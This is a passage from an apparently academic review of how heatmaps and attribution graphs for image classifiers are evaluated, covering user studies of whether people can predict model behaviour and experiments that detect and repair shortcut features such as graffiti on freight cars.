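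The closest precedent is *FaCT* (2025), which writes a logit as a sum of concept contributions and traces each one back to the pixels. It distinguishes the pixels that activate a concept from the pixels behind the concept's contribution to the logit. These can differ if "green" is active on both an apple and a leaf, but only its activation on the apple contributes to the logit. In practice, FaCT's maps of the two looked the same, but they may differ for attribution graphs.

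FunnyBirds would be a good test of the combined map because its correct answers do not depend on human expectations. Researchers could add up $R_p$ within each bird part and compute the same correctness score as for the heatmaps. They could also test individual nodes by removing the beak and checking that the features whose heatmaps lie on it weaken the most. As a control, they could replace each causal heatmap with a map of where the feature is active. If the score stayed the same, the causal maps would not be worth the extra computation.

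## Do the explanations help people predict the model's behaviour?

An explanation can pass every test described so far and still be useless to readers because it is too complicated to follow or leaves out what they need to know. User studies directly test whether explanations are useful to people, but they measure at least four different things.

Suppose a heatmap for the earlier model, which recognizes boats mainly by the water around them, is bright over the water. Any of four things can happen without the others: a person may like the heatmap because it looks sharp, correctly understand that it points at the water, predict that the model will fail on a photograph of a boat in a car park, or make a better decision, such as not relying on the model in a boatyard.

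Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations of it. Of the four kinds of understanding, it is the hardest to fake, because an appealing but misleading explanation should lead to wrong predictions.

Some recent studies of heatmaps don't test whether people can predict the model's behaviour. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants tried to name an object from the region that a heatmap highlighted, and later chose the clearest heatmaps. A plain outline of the object would do well on both tasks, regardless of which parts of the image the model had used. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people to work out from a heatmap which class the model was focusing on in a photograph with at least two kinds of object. This tests whether people understand the heatmap, but not whether they could predict the model's answer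 for another photograph.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked participants to rate how well they understood an explanation method. Their average rating was 3.8 out of 5 after a task using it, and fell to 3.5 once they saw how badly they had scored. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) therefore separates studies that ask clinicians whether a tool would make them more accurate from studies that measure their accuracy.

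### Predicting the model on new images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of whether heatmaps help people predict a model's answers, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and gave each person one kind of heatmap for one task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heatmaps.

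Hiding the heatmaps during the test matters because a heatmap can reveal the model's prediction. If a method drew a different shape for each class, participants could identify the prediction from the shape without learning anything about how the model works.

One control group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of the visually striking parts of each image, computed without the model, in case any heatmap at all made people pay more attention. The score for a method after $K$ training images is

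$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

For example, people who trained with Grad-CAM on photographs of huskies and wolves reached 84.1% accuracy in the last session, compared with 62.9% for people who saw no heatmaps, a ratio of 1.34. The table shows the scores over all three sessions. Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes.

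| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency map (plain gradient) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky and wolf model, an InceptionV1, relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. The researchers chose images so that the model was wrong on half of them, so participants could not succeed by naming the animal themselves. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped significantly. In the leaf task, participants predicted how a model would sort leaves from two plant families that they could not tell apart by shape. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped there, probably because fine detail such as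 veins mattered.

No heatmap helped people predict how a ResNet-50 would classify kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused. Colin and colleagues again showed equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. They suspect that people needed to know what the model detected in the highlighted region, which a heatmap does not show. In support, they report that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in the two classes.

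That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across only three tasks. The fox task may simply have been too hard. People without heatmaps predicted the model correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and 15 examples may be too few to learn an irregular pattern of mistakes from any explanation. The experiment also didn't test whether a "what" explanation would have helped, because nobody received one.

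The methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to participants on the two tasks where heatmaps helped, so a good deletion score cannot replace a user study. This result does not show that faithfulness makes explanations worse, because the deletion score is itself flawed.

### Judging whether the model is right

People often use a model's explanation to decide whether to accept its answer. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) studied this decision with 320 members of the public and a ResNet-34. Participants saw a photograph, the model's label and its confidence, and said whether the label was correct. Most groups also saw a visual explanation. One group instead saw the three training images of the predicted class whose late activations in the model were most similar to the photograph's.

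The researchers included a heatmap from a separate network that highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. Extremal perturbation, another method in the study, searches for the small area of the image that best preserves the class score. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
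| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Confidence and the classifier-blind heatmap | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar images than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either similar images or extremal perturbation than with the model's confidence alone. People accepted too many wrong labels, whatever they were shown. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third contained small changes designed to fool the model, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dogs.

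Heatmaps look better when only unaltered photographs are counted and each kind is weighted by how often it occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.79%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.77%. However, people shown the classifier-blind heatmap also beat the automatic rule by at least about six points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drawing people's attention to the object, without telling them anything about the model.

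The similar images may work for a comparable reason. When the model labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the three lorikeets shown as similar images had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so participants could reject the label. Grad-CAM only highlighted the bird. The examples showed people what a lorikeet looks like, which helped them judge the label but may not have helped them predict the model's behaviour.

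In a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the six who used similar images were also right more often (76.67% of the time) than the five who used Grad-CAM (68.00%).

Kim and colleagues separated trust from the ability to find errors in 19 studies of 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In the others, they saw explanations for four possible classes, without the class names, and picked either the correct class or the one that the model had chosen. These are the results for Grad-CAM, in percent:

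| Task | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Picked the correct class (chance is 25) | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Picked the model's class (chance is 25) | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Participants believed two thirds of the wrong bird predictions, almost the same share as for correct ones. But the last row shows that the heatmaps did contain information about the model. When the model was wrong about a bird, participants identified the species it had predicted about twice as often as chance, but they identified the correct species no more often than chance.

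Kim and colleagues did not include a group without explanations because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The study therefore does not show that heatmaps increased people's trust, since people may believe about two thirds of predictions by default.

The heatmaps were also visible during the test, so people may have recognized the model's choice by its tidier map. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people give inconsistently. This objection applies mainly to the models in HIVE that compare parts of an image with stored examples, and less to the Grad-CAM results.

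Participants still valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate than one with them before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses.

In both studies, localization scores poorly predicted how well people performed. For Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between three such scores and the accuracy of people's judgements.

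### Approving a defective model

A company deciding whether to release a model must judge more than whether one label is right. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a firm that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and a heatmap made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, on a scale from 1 to 5.

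Testers gave the sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three kinds of heatmap. They firmly rejected a model whose top layer had random weights, and gave one trained on wrong labels medians of 1, 2 and 1. But they said this was because the models' predictions were wrong, and rarely mentioned the heatmaps.

A model that had learned to rely on the background was a more revealing case. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and most testers said the heatmap did not highlight the part they expected. The heatmaps seem to have made people suspicious, though some testers still recommended the model. Every tester saw heatmaps, so we cannot tell from the study how many would have approved the model without them. Adebayo and colleagues also note that people may depend less on the predictions when they cannot judge whether a label is right.

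None of these four experiments included attention rollout, so there is no comparable evidence that it helps people predict a model or make decisions.

### Studies with clinicians

The clearest benefit comes from a study of radiologists, who have more relevant knowledge than most online participants. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of a model. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw heatmaps than when they saw only the model's output. They followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong, which the participants in HIVE failed to do.

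The format of the explanation also matters, but not always in the direction that Nguyen and colleagues found. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a user study with professional sleep scorers, summarizes two earlier studies of clinicians. In the first, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave radiologists either explanations of features in the image at hand or comparisons with typical examples. Those given feature explanations were more accurate and more willing to take the model's advice. Radiologists already know what a lesion looks like, so examples may add less for them than for someone who has never seen a lorikeet. In the second, Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, while experts did not gain significantly.

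Another recent study is less encouraging. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave the highest ratings to a box around the finding combined with a written report. Across all explanation types, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses.

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged heatmaps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were too broad and often off target, and five fully distrusted the model. Their distrust may have been the right response to a bad explanation, but it does not show whether the heatmaps made diagnoses better or worse.

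Clinicians' stated opinions of a model may also differ from how they use it. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that some clinicians reported scepticism about a model's advice but relied on it anyway. Accuracy is the outcome that matters most to patients, but a radiologist can become more accurate with a model's help without being able to predict its behaviour on the next scan.

### Features and concepts

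Studies of learned features have mostly tested whether people can interpret them. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 non-experts found features more interpretable than neurons, but they did not have to predict anything. A person can understand a "green" feature without knowing how the model will classify a green apple.

Chiaburu and colleagues set a harder task. Participants looked at five images that strongly activated a feature in DINO, worked out what it responded to, and predicted how active it would be in each of 16 parts of ten other images. This tests the simulatability of a single feature rather than of the model's output.

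The work was also slow, taking people an average of 25 minutes for two features, one for bare branches and one for water. At that rate, the 36 features in a circuit like the one for the Granny Smith apple (three in each of 12 layers) would take seven and a half hours. Readers of a graph therefore have to accept most of the feature names without checking them.

Elisha and colleagues tested concepts with 58 people. Each question highlighted one concept in an image and offered five candidates from the same class, each illustrated with example images. Participants had to find the match, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. ConEx, which builds heatmaps from named concepts, was compared with two older methods that find concepts automatically:

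| Method | Correct matches, % | Concepts that people found recognizable, % |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.13 | 70.48 |
| ACE | 58.47 | 49.51 |
| MCD | 34.32 | 62.28 |

People found more of MCD's concepts recognizable than ACE's, but the difference was not statistically significant. They matched far fewer of MCD's concepts correctly, so this is another case where an explanation can seem clearer than it is. The study had no group with ordinary heatmaps, and nobody had to predict the classifier's output.

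Two designs from November 2026 come closer to an attribution graph. One of them, *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026), links features for parts of an image to features for the whole image. Its user study covers the interpretability of the explanations and the names of the concepts. The links are a learned approximation of how the two sets of features go together, whereas an attribution graph tries to trace the model's own computation.

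*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) describes a classifier whose computation is a small graph, with up to six parts of an object and 15 links between them. Its explanations predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for other part-based vision transformers. The measurement didn't involve people, but someone who perfectly understood and trusted one of the other models' explanations would still often predict the wrong effect.

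People may also need much more preparation to use feature-based explanations than heatmaps. For *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers met each participant for two hours. They explained sparse autoencoders, taught the participant to use their software and set practice questions before the participant explored a text classifier's features. Participants in the experiment by Colin and colleagues finished in five to eight minutes.

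### Replacing people with language models

User studies take time and money, so some researchers use language models as simulated participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of text classifiers this way. The language model first reads a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, and sometimes the concepts behind each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts, this time without being shown explanations for them.

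Running 24,560 different settings with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, cost about $7, whereas Colin and colleagues paid their participants about $1,600 in total. Concepts from sparse autoencoders tied for second place among five methods. They ranked above giving no explanation, while two of the other methods ranked below it.

But explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The study also acknowledges that people might not rank the methods in the same order.

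A follow-up by some of the same researchers explains why the scores can mislead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models only the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations. On several datasets, they still predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time. The classifier was right on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. If $q$ is the share of the classifier's mistakes that the simulator reproduces, a score of 70% requires

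$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times q \geq 0.7, \qquad \text{so} \quad q \geq 0.4$$

The simulators shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions. Some texts are probably ambiguous in a way that misleads both. Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the four language models tested, and lowered them for the fourth.

The content of the explanation sometimes made little difference to the score. For a classifier that sorts biographies by profession, one method described a concept for "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods scored 0.712 on that group of professions.

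Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but creates another. The researchers made a deliberately empty explanation whose only concept for each class was its name. It beat every real method, because the simulator could learn from it that Class_0 meant "surgeon". They recommend using such an explanation as a control, testing more of the classifier's mistakes and using several language models.

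These experiments involved only text, but the same problems could easily arise with images. A language model that accepts images would probably recognize a dog in a photograph and answer "dog" without using the explanation. Attribution graphs could also leak the class name, since the last layers of the Granny Smith circuit contain a feature active only for Granny Smiths. Simulated users may help test a study design, but they can't yet replace people in a comparison of heatmaps and graphs.

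### A study that compares both

No published study appears to have given people heatmaps and attribution graphs for the same vision model. The existing results cannot stand in for one, because they come from different models, tasks and participants. The design of Colin and colleagues would be a good starting point, with random assignment to one of six groups:

| Group | What participants see with each training image and prediction | Purpose |
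|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing more | Baseline |
| Heatmap | A heatmap for the predicted class | Main comparison |
| Classifier-blind heatmap | A map of the most conspicuous object | Checks whether any heatmap helps |
| Graph | A pruned attribution graph with names and example images | Main comparison |
| Feature list | The same features without edges | Checks whether the edges help |
| Decoy graph | A similar graph of active features that barely affect the logit | Checks whether any sensible-looking graph helps |

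The supervised vision transformer from the residual replacement model would be a practical choice because researchers have already trained autoencoders for it and labelled many of its features. The graphs should have about three features per layer, and the study should first measure how faithful graphs of that size are. The heatmap should come from a class-specific method that has done well in deletion tests on the same model.

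Every group would get 20 minutes of training, including practice questions on reading what they are shown. They would then study 15 images for one minute each. Without a fixed time, people might learn more from graphs only because they looked at the images for longer. But a minute may be too short for a graph, so a second version should set no time limit and record how long people take.

In the test, participants would predict the model's answers for 30 new images without seeing any explanations. The model should be wrong on half of them, so that knowing the right answer does not help. Some images should differ from a training image in one property, such as an apple recoloured from green to red. The main outcome would be the percentage of the model's answers that participants predict correctly. Ratings of clarity and confidence would be secondary.

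The study should include one pair of classes that the model separates by background and another, like the foxes, where the evidence is in the same place for both classes. If Colin and colleagues are right about why heatmaps failed, graphs should have their largest advantage over heatmaps on the second pair. If people predicted the model's behaviour as well with the feature list as with the graph, the edges would add nothing useful to the feature names.

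The number of participants depends on how much people's scores vary. For two groups, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level requires about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, which also used 30 scored questions per person, the standard deviation was at most 11.4 percentage points. With $\sigma = 12$ and $\delta = 5$, each group needs about 90 people, or 540 in total. At the $12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, a 45-minute session for all of them would cost about $4,900.

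## Can the explanations expose and correct reliance on shortcuts?

The best-known shortcut revealed by a heatmap is a line of text crediting the source of horse photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models that both scored well on a standard collection of everyday photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to produce heatmaps for both models. For some horse photographs, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest over the text in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this text, which nobody had noticed before.

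Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. Cutting out the tag clearly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

Heatmaps also helped them find a shortcut in the neural network. They had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without seeing anything wrong, but when they used software to group similar heatmaps, an unexpected group appeared for aeroplanes. The network was responding to the padding added at the image borders to make each picture square. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

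Clark and colleagues question how much the horse heatmap proves. Their experiment with watermarked images of cats and dogs included layer-wise relevance propagation with the same settings. The networks trained with an informative watermark relied on it. Their AUC, the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image, fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when the watermark became equally common in both classes. But the heatmaps highlighted the watermark even more strongly for networks that had never seen one in training.

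A tag highlighted in the heatmap is therefore a reason to edit the image and run the model again. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this, and their edits established that the model used the tag.

### Looking without knowing what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a shortcut when they don't know which one to expect. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of the training images in datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

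To confirm that a model relied on the planted cue, the researchers added the cue to images of other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class linked to the cue, they counted the model as relying on it. A normal model's switch rate had to stay below 10%. They tested four kinds of saliency map on convolutional networks, but not Grad-CAM or attention rollout.

The table shows their results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag. The numbers are structural similarity scores, where 1 means that two maps are identical.

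| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps find the tag fairly well when the user has tagged images. But the scores in the second row are not much lower, so the heatmaps would often raise a false alarm about a normal model. For dog photographs, the plain gradient's map matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71).

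The third row represents a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the shortcut in this case. Three of the four scores are low, so the two models' maps did differ. However, a user rarely has a normal model for comparison, and no heatmap of an untagged image can highlight the tag.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. One group received a warning about possible shortcuts and the other did not. These are the median ratings for a model that relied on a shortcut, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

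| What participants saw besides the predictions | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Only the people who were warned and used TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, so someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can test for it.

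A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this task, and argues that some may work even when the shortcut is unknown.

### Blur and tint

Adebayo and colleagues found that none of the four saliency methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Even a heatmap that correctly highlighted the background could mislead, because it would not show that the blur mattered, and a viewer would probably conclude that the model had recognized the scene.

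A cue that covers the whole image is harder still. Suppose a "wolf" logit of 6 gets 3 from the animal, which fills 10 of 196 patches, and 3 from a blue tint over the entire photograph. If a heatmap divides the credit perfectly, the scores are

$$\text{animal patches: } \frac{3}{10} + \frac{3}{196} \approx 0.315, \qquad \text{other patches: } \frac{3}{196} \approx 0.015$$

The wolf's patches are about 21 times as bright as the rest. A viewer would conclude that the model relies on the wolf, although half of the evidence comes from the tint.

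Localization scores can't detect this problem either. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave bird photographs random labels, so that the birds were useless for classification. They then altered the images of one class with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. An accurate model had to use the alteration, so a correct heatmap should put 100% of its importance in the altered area.

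Zhou and colleagues tested five methods on a ResNet-34, including plain gradients and Grad-CAM, and none consistently concentrated importance on the altered part of the image. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance in altered areas that covered 40% of the image. However, even a random heatmap would score 100% if the alteration covered the whole image. Most methods did not get consistently better as the alteration became more visible.

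One possible solution is to divide importance among image properties, such as lightness, instead of among regions. Clark and colleagues tried this with photographs of animals and vehicles. They darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images, and the networks came to depend heavily on lightness. The networks' AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when lightness no longer indicated the class.

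The researchers then split the importance among hue, lightness and saturation. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter test images, whether or not lightness had been informative in training. The fifth, deconvolution, which is related to guided backpropagation, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and lightened images, but only for networks that had learned the shortcut.

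An attribution graph could in principle do better. The wolf graph would show the blue tint as one node with a contribution of 3, equal to the animal's, but only if the dictionary has learned a "blue tint" feature. No one appears to have tested this with a planted blur or tint.

### Graffiti on freight cars

The clearest evidence that a graph can help with shortcuts comes from a naturally occurring shortcut. ImageNet's training photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and many classifiers label images of graffiti "freight car" even when there is no train.

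Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, discovered this shortcut without an attribution graph. They started with the neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 and calculated how much each one contributed to a class logit. They then used principal component analysis to combine contributions that vary together across the training images of that class. This splits the logit for class $k$ into components:

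$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

For each class, a person looked at ten components. Each component came with an image generated to activate it, the five training images that activated it most, and Grad-CAM maps for all six images. The person marked a component as a shortcut if all three kinds of evidence pointed to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 shortcuts in 233 classes remained.

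According to Neuhaus and colleagues, an earlier study that relied mainly on heatmaps of single neurons reported no shortcut for freight cars. Its main criterion was whether the heatmap fell outside the object, so it could easily miss graffiti, which is painted on the car. Neuhaus and colleagues add that the study also missed shortcuts because the neurons it examined for each class were often too similar to one another.

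They also collected real photographs that show a shortcut without the class object, 75 for each of 100 classes. A good model should give these a lower class probability than images that contain the object, and the AUC measures how often it does. Suppose two freight cars get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and two graffiti-covered walls get 0.7 and 0.2. The freight car has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

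To correct a model, their method SpuFix removes the positive contributions of the shortcut components, $S_k$:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

If graffiti contributes 4 to a "freight car" logit of 10, the corrected logit is 6. To correct a different model, SpuFix finds the direction in that model's last hidden layer that best matches the component, using all the training images of the class. Neither step involves retraining.

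*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examined the same shortcut using a graph for a single photograph. In the graph's last layer, a "freight car" feature received input from three features in layer 9, which stood for graffiti, containers and wheels. A heatmap might highlight the same parts of the train, but the graph gives graffiti its own node, which researchers can remove.

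They did this for seven classes, removing one feature from layer 9 for each. Besides graffiti, the features stood for:

- bird feeders, for hummingbirds
- eucalyptus, for koalas
- water jets, for fireboats
- labels, for hard discs
- houses or a river, for gondolas
- tennis courts or players, for rackets

| Supervised vision transformer | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC, seven classes |
|---|---|---|
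| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Removing one feature per class achieved about 79% of SpuFix's improvement, which is a good result given that the researchers chose each feature from the graph of a single image. It also suggests that the graffiti feature has a similar role in many images, which a graph for one photograph can't show by itself.

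However, the experiment does not test whether graphs can reveal unknown shortcuts. The researchers took classes with known shortcuts, chose images that contained them and looked for the matching node. Someone who did not suspect that the model relied on graffiti might have read the same graph as a sensible description of a freight car.

The seven classes may also be unusually easy to correct. Over all 100 classes, SpuFix raised the mean AUC of another vision transformer of the same size only from 0.850 to 0.859.

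The stable accuracy is weak evidence that the model still recognizes the seven classes as well as before, because they make up only 350 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. A drop of 0.001 is about 50 images. If most of those were in the seven classes, the model would have become considerably worse at recognizing them. Accuracy for each class would show whether this happened.

The study also didn't compare its edits with removing other features. Removing "wheel" should reduce the scores of real freight cars more than those of graffiti-covered walls, and so lower the AUC. If it raised the AUC instead, the improvement would have little to do with identifying the shortcut.

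The experiment also does not show that the edges were necessary. A list of the layer 9 features with the largest effects on the logit might have led to the same choice, and SpuFix did slightly better without sparse features or a graph.

### Misleading text in images

Żukowska and colleagues corrected a related weakness in CLIP using circuits of attention heads and MLPs, without sparse features. The model can misidentify an object when the name of something else is written on the image. To find the connections responsible, they applied their method, Vi-CD, to pairs of images that differed only in the added text. They did this for 13 words that often fooled the model.

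For each part of the circuit, they averaged the difference in activations between images with and without the text. This gave a direction $v$ for each patch. When the model processes a new image, their correction removes some of that direction from the activation $h$:

$$h' = h - s\,\max(c, 0)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\|v\|^2}$$

The number $s$ sets the strength of the correction. If $h = (3, 4)$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $s = 0.5$, then $c = 3$ and the corrected activation is $(1.5, 4)$. If $h = (-3, 4)$, the activation stays the same. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

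The table gives results in percent, before and after steering, at settings that cut the attack's success rate by at least 90%.

| Added text | Attack success | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Small | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| In a border around the image | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

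Steering against large text nearly eliminated the attack and recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.2 percentage points. Correcting for text in a border lowered it by 7.2 points. Steering with random circuits of the same size did not protect against the attack. The freight car experiment lacks this control.

Like the freight car edits, this method requires researchers to know the shortcut in advance, because they need images with and without the text. Vi-CD's standard class circuits are poorly suited to finding new shortcuts. The copies with the object painted over keep the background, so a circuit for hummingbirds would leave out the bird feeder. Painting over a freight car also removes its graffiti, so the circuit could include connections for graffiti without distinguishing them from connections for the car.

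### Could a heatmap have led to the same repair?

A researcher could have got the same idea from a heatmap that highlighted graffiti, and there are several ways to act on it. The simplest is to cover the graffiti before the image is given to the model. Covering works well for the tag on horse photographs, which is small and separate from the horse. But graffiti can cover much of a freight car, so masking it would hide part of the car, and someone would have to find the graffiti in every new image.

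Retraining a model on changed data can correct its reliance on a shortcut. If a model uses graffiti to recognize freight cars, researchers could remove the graffiti from some freight car photographs and add graffiti to images of other classes, so that it no longer predicts the label. Adebayo and colleagues describe a method by Plumb and colleagues (2021) that identifies patterns a model relies on, determines which are shortcuts and changes the training data to correct them. Retraining takes more computation than removing a feature from the model, but it can teach the model to use better evidence.

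Heatmaps have already helped repair this shortcut. Neuhaus and colleagues used Grad-CAM as one of three checks when identifying the components that SpuFix removes. The results for the seven classes therefore don't show that graphs are better than heatmaps for correcting shortcuts.

A fair comparison would test detection and correction separately. Researchers could test detection with the same groups as in the user study proposed earlier. Some models should have planted shortcuts, including a tint over the whole image, and others should have none. Participants should write down any cue they suspect, without knowing which models have shortcuts. If they reported a shortcut in 80% of the models that had one but also in 60% of those that didn't, the explanation would be of little use.

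To test correction, researchers should apply the same kind of repair to every group's suspected cues. They could collect images with and without the cue, average the difference in layer 9 activations and remove that direction, much as Żukowska and colleagues do. This method requires only the name of the cue, so it works equally well when the suspicion came from a heatmap. The group with graphs could also remove the feature itself, which would show whether having a ready-made node improves the repair or only saves the work of collecting images.

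The researchers should compare each repair with removing a random active feature and with removing a legitimate one, such as "wheel". Besides the AUC, they should report each repaired class's accuracy on images with and without the cue, and the time people spent, including the time to train and label the dictionary.
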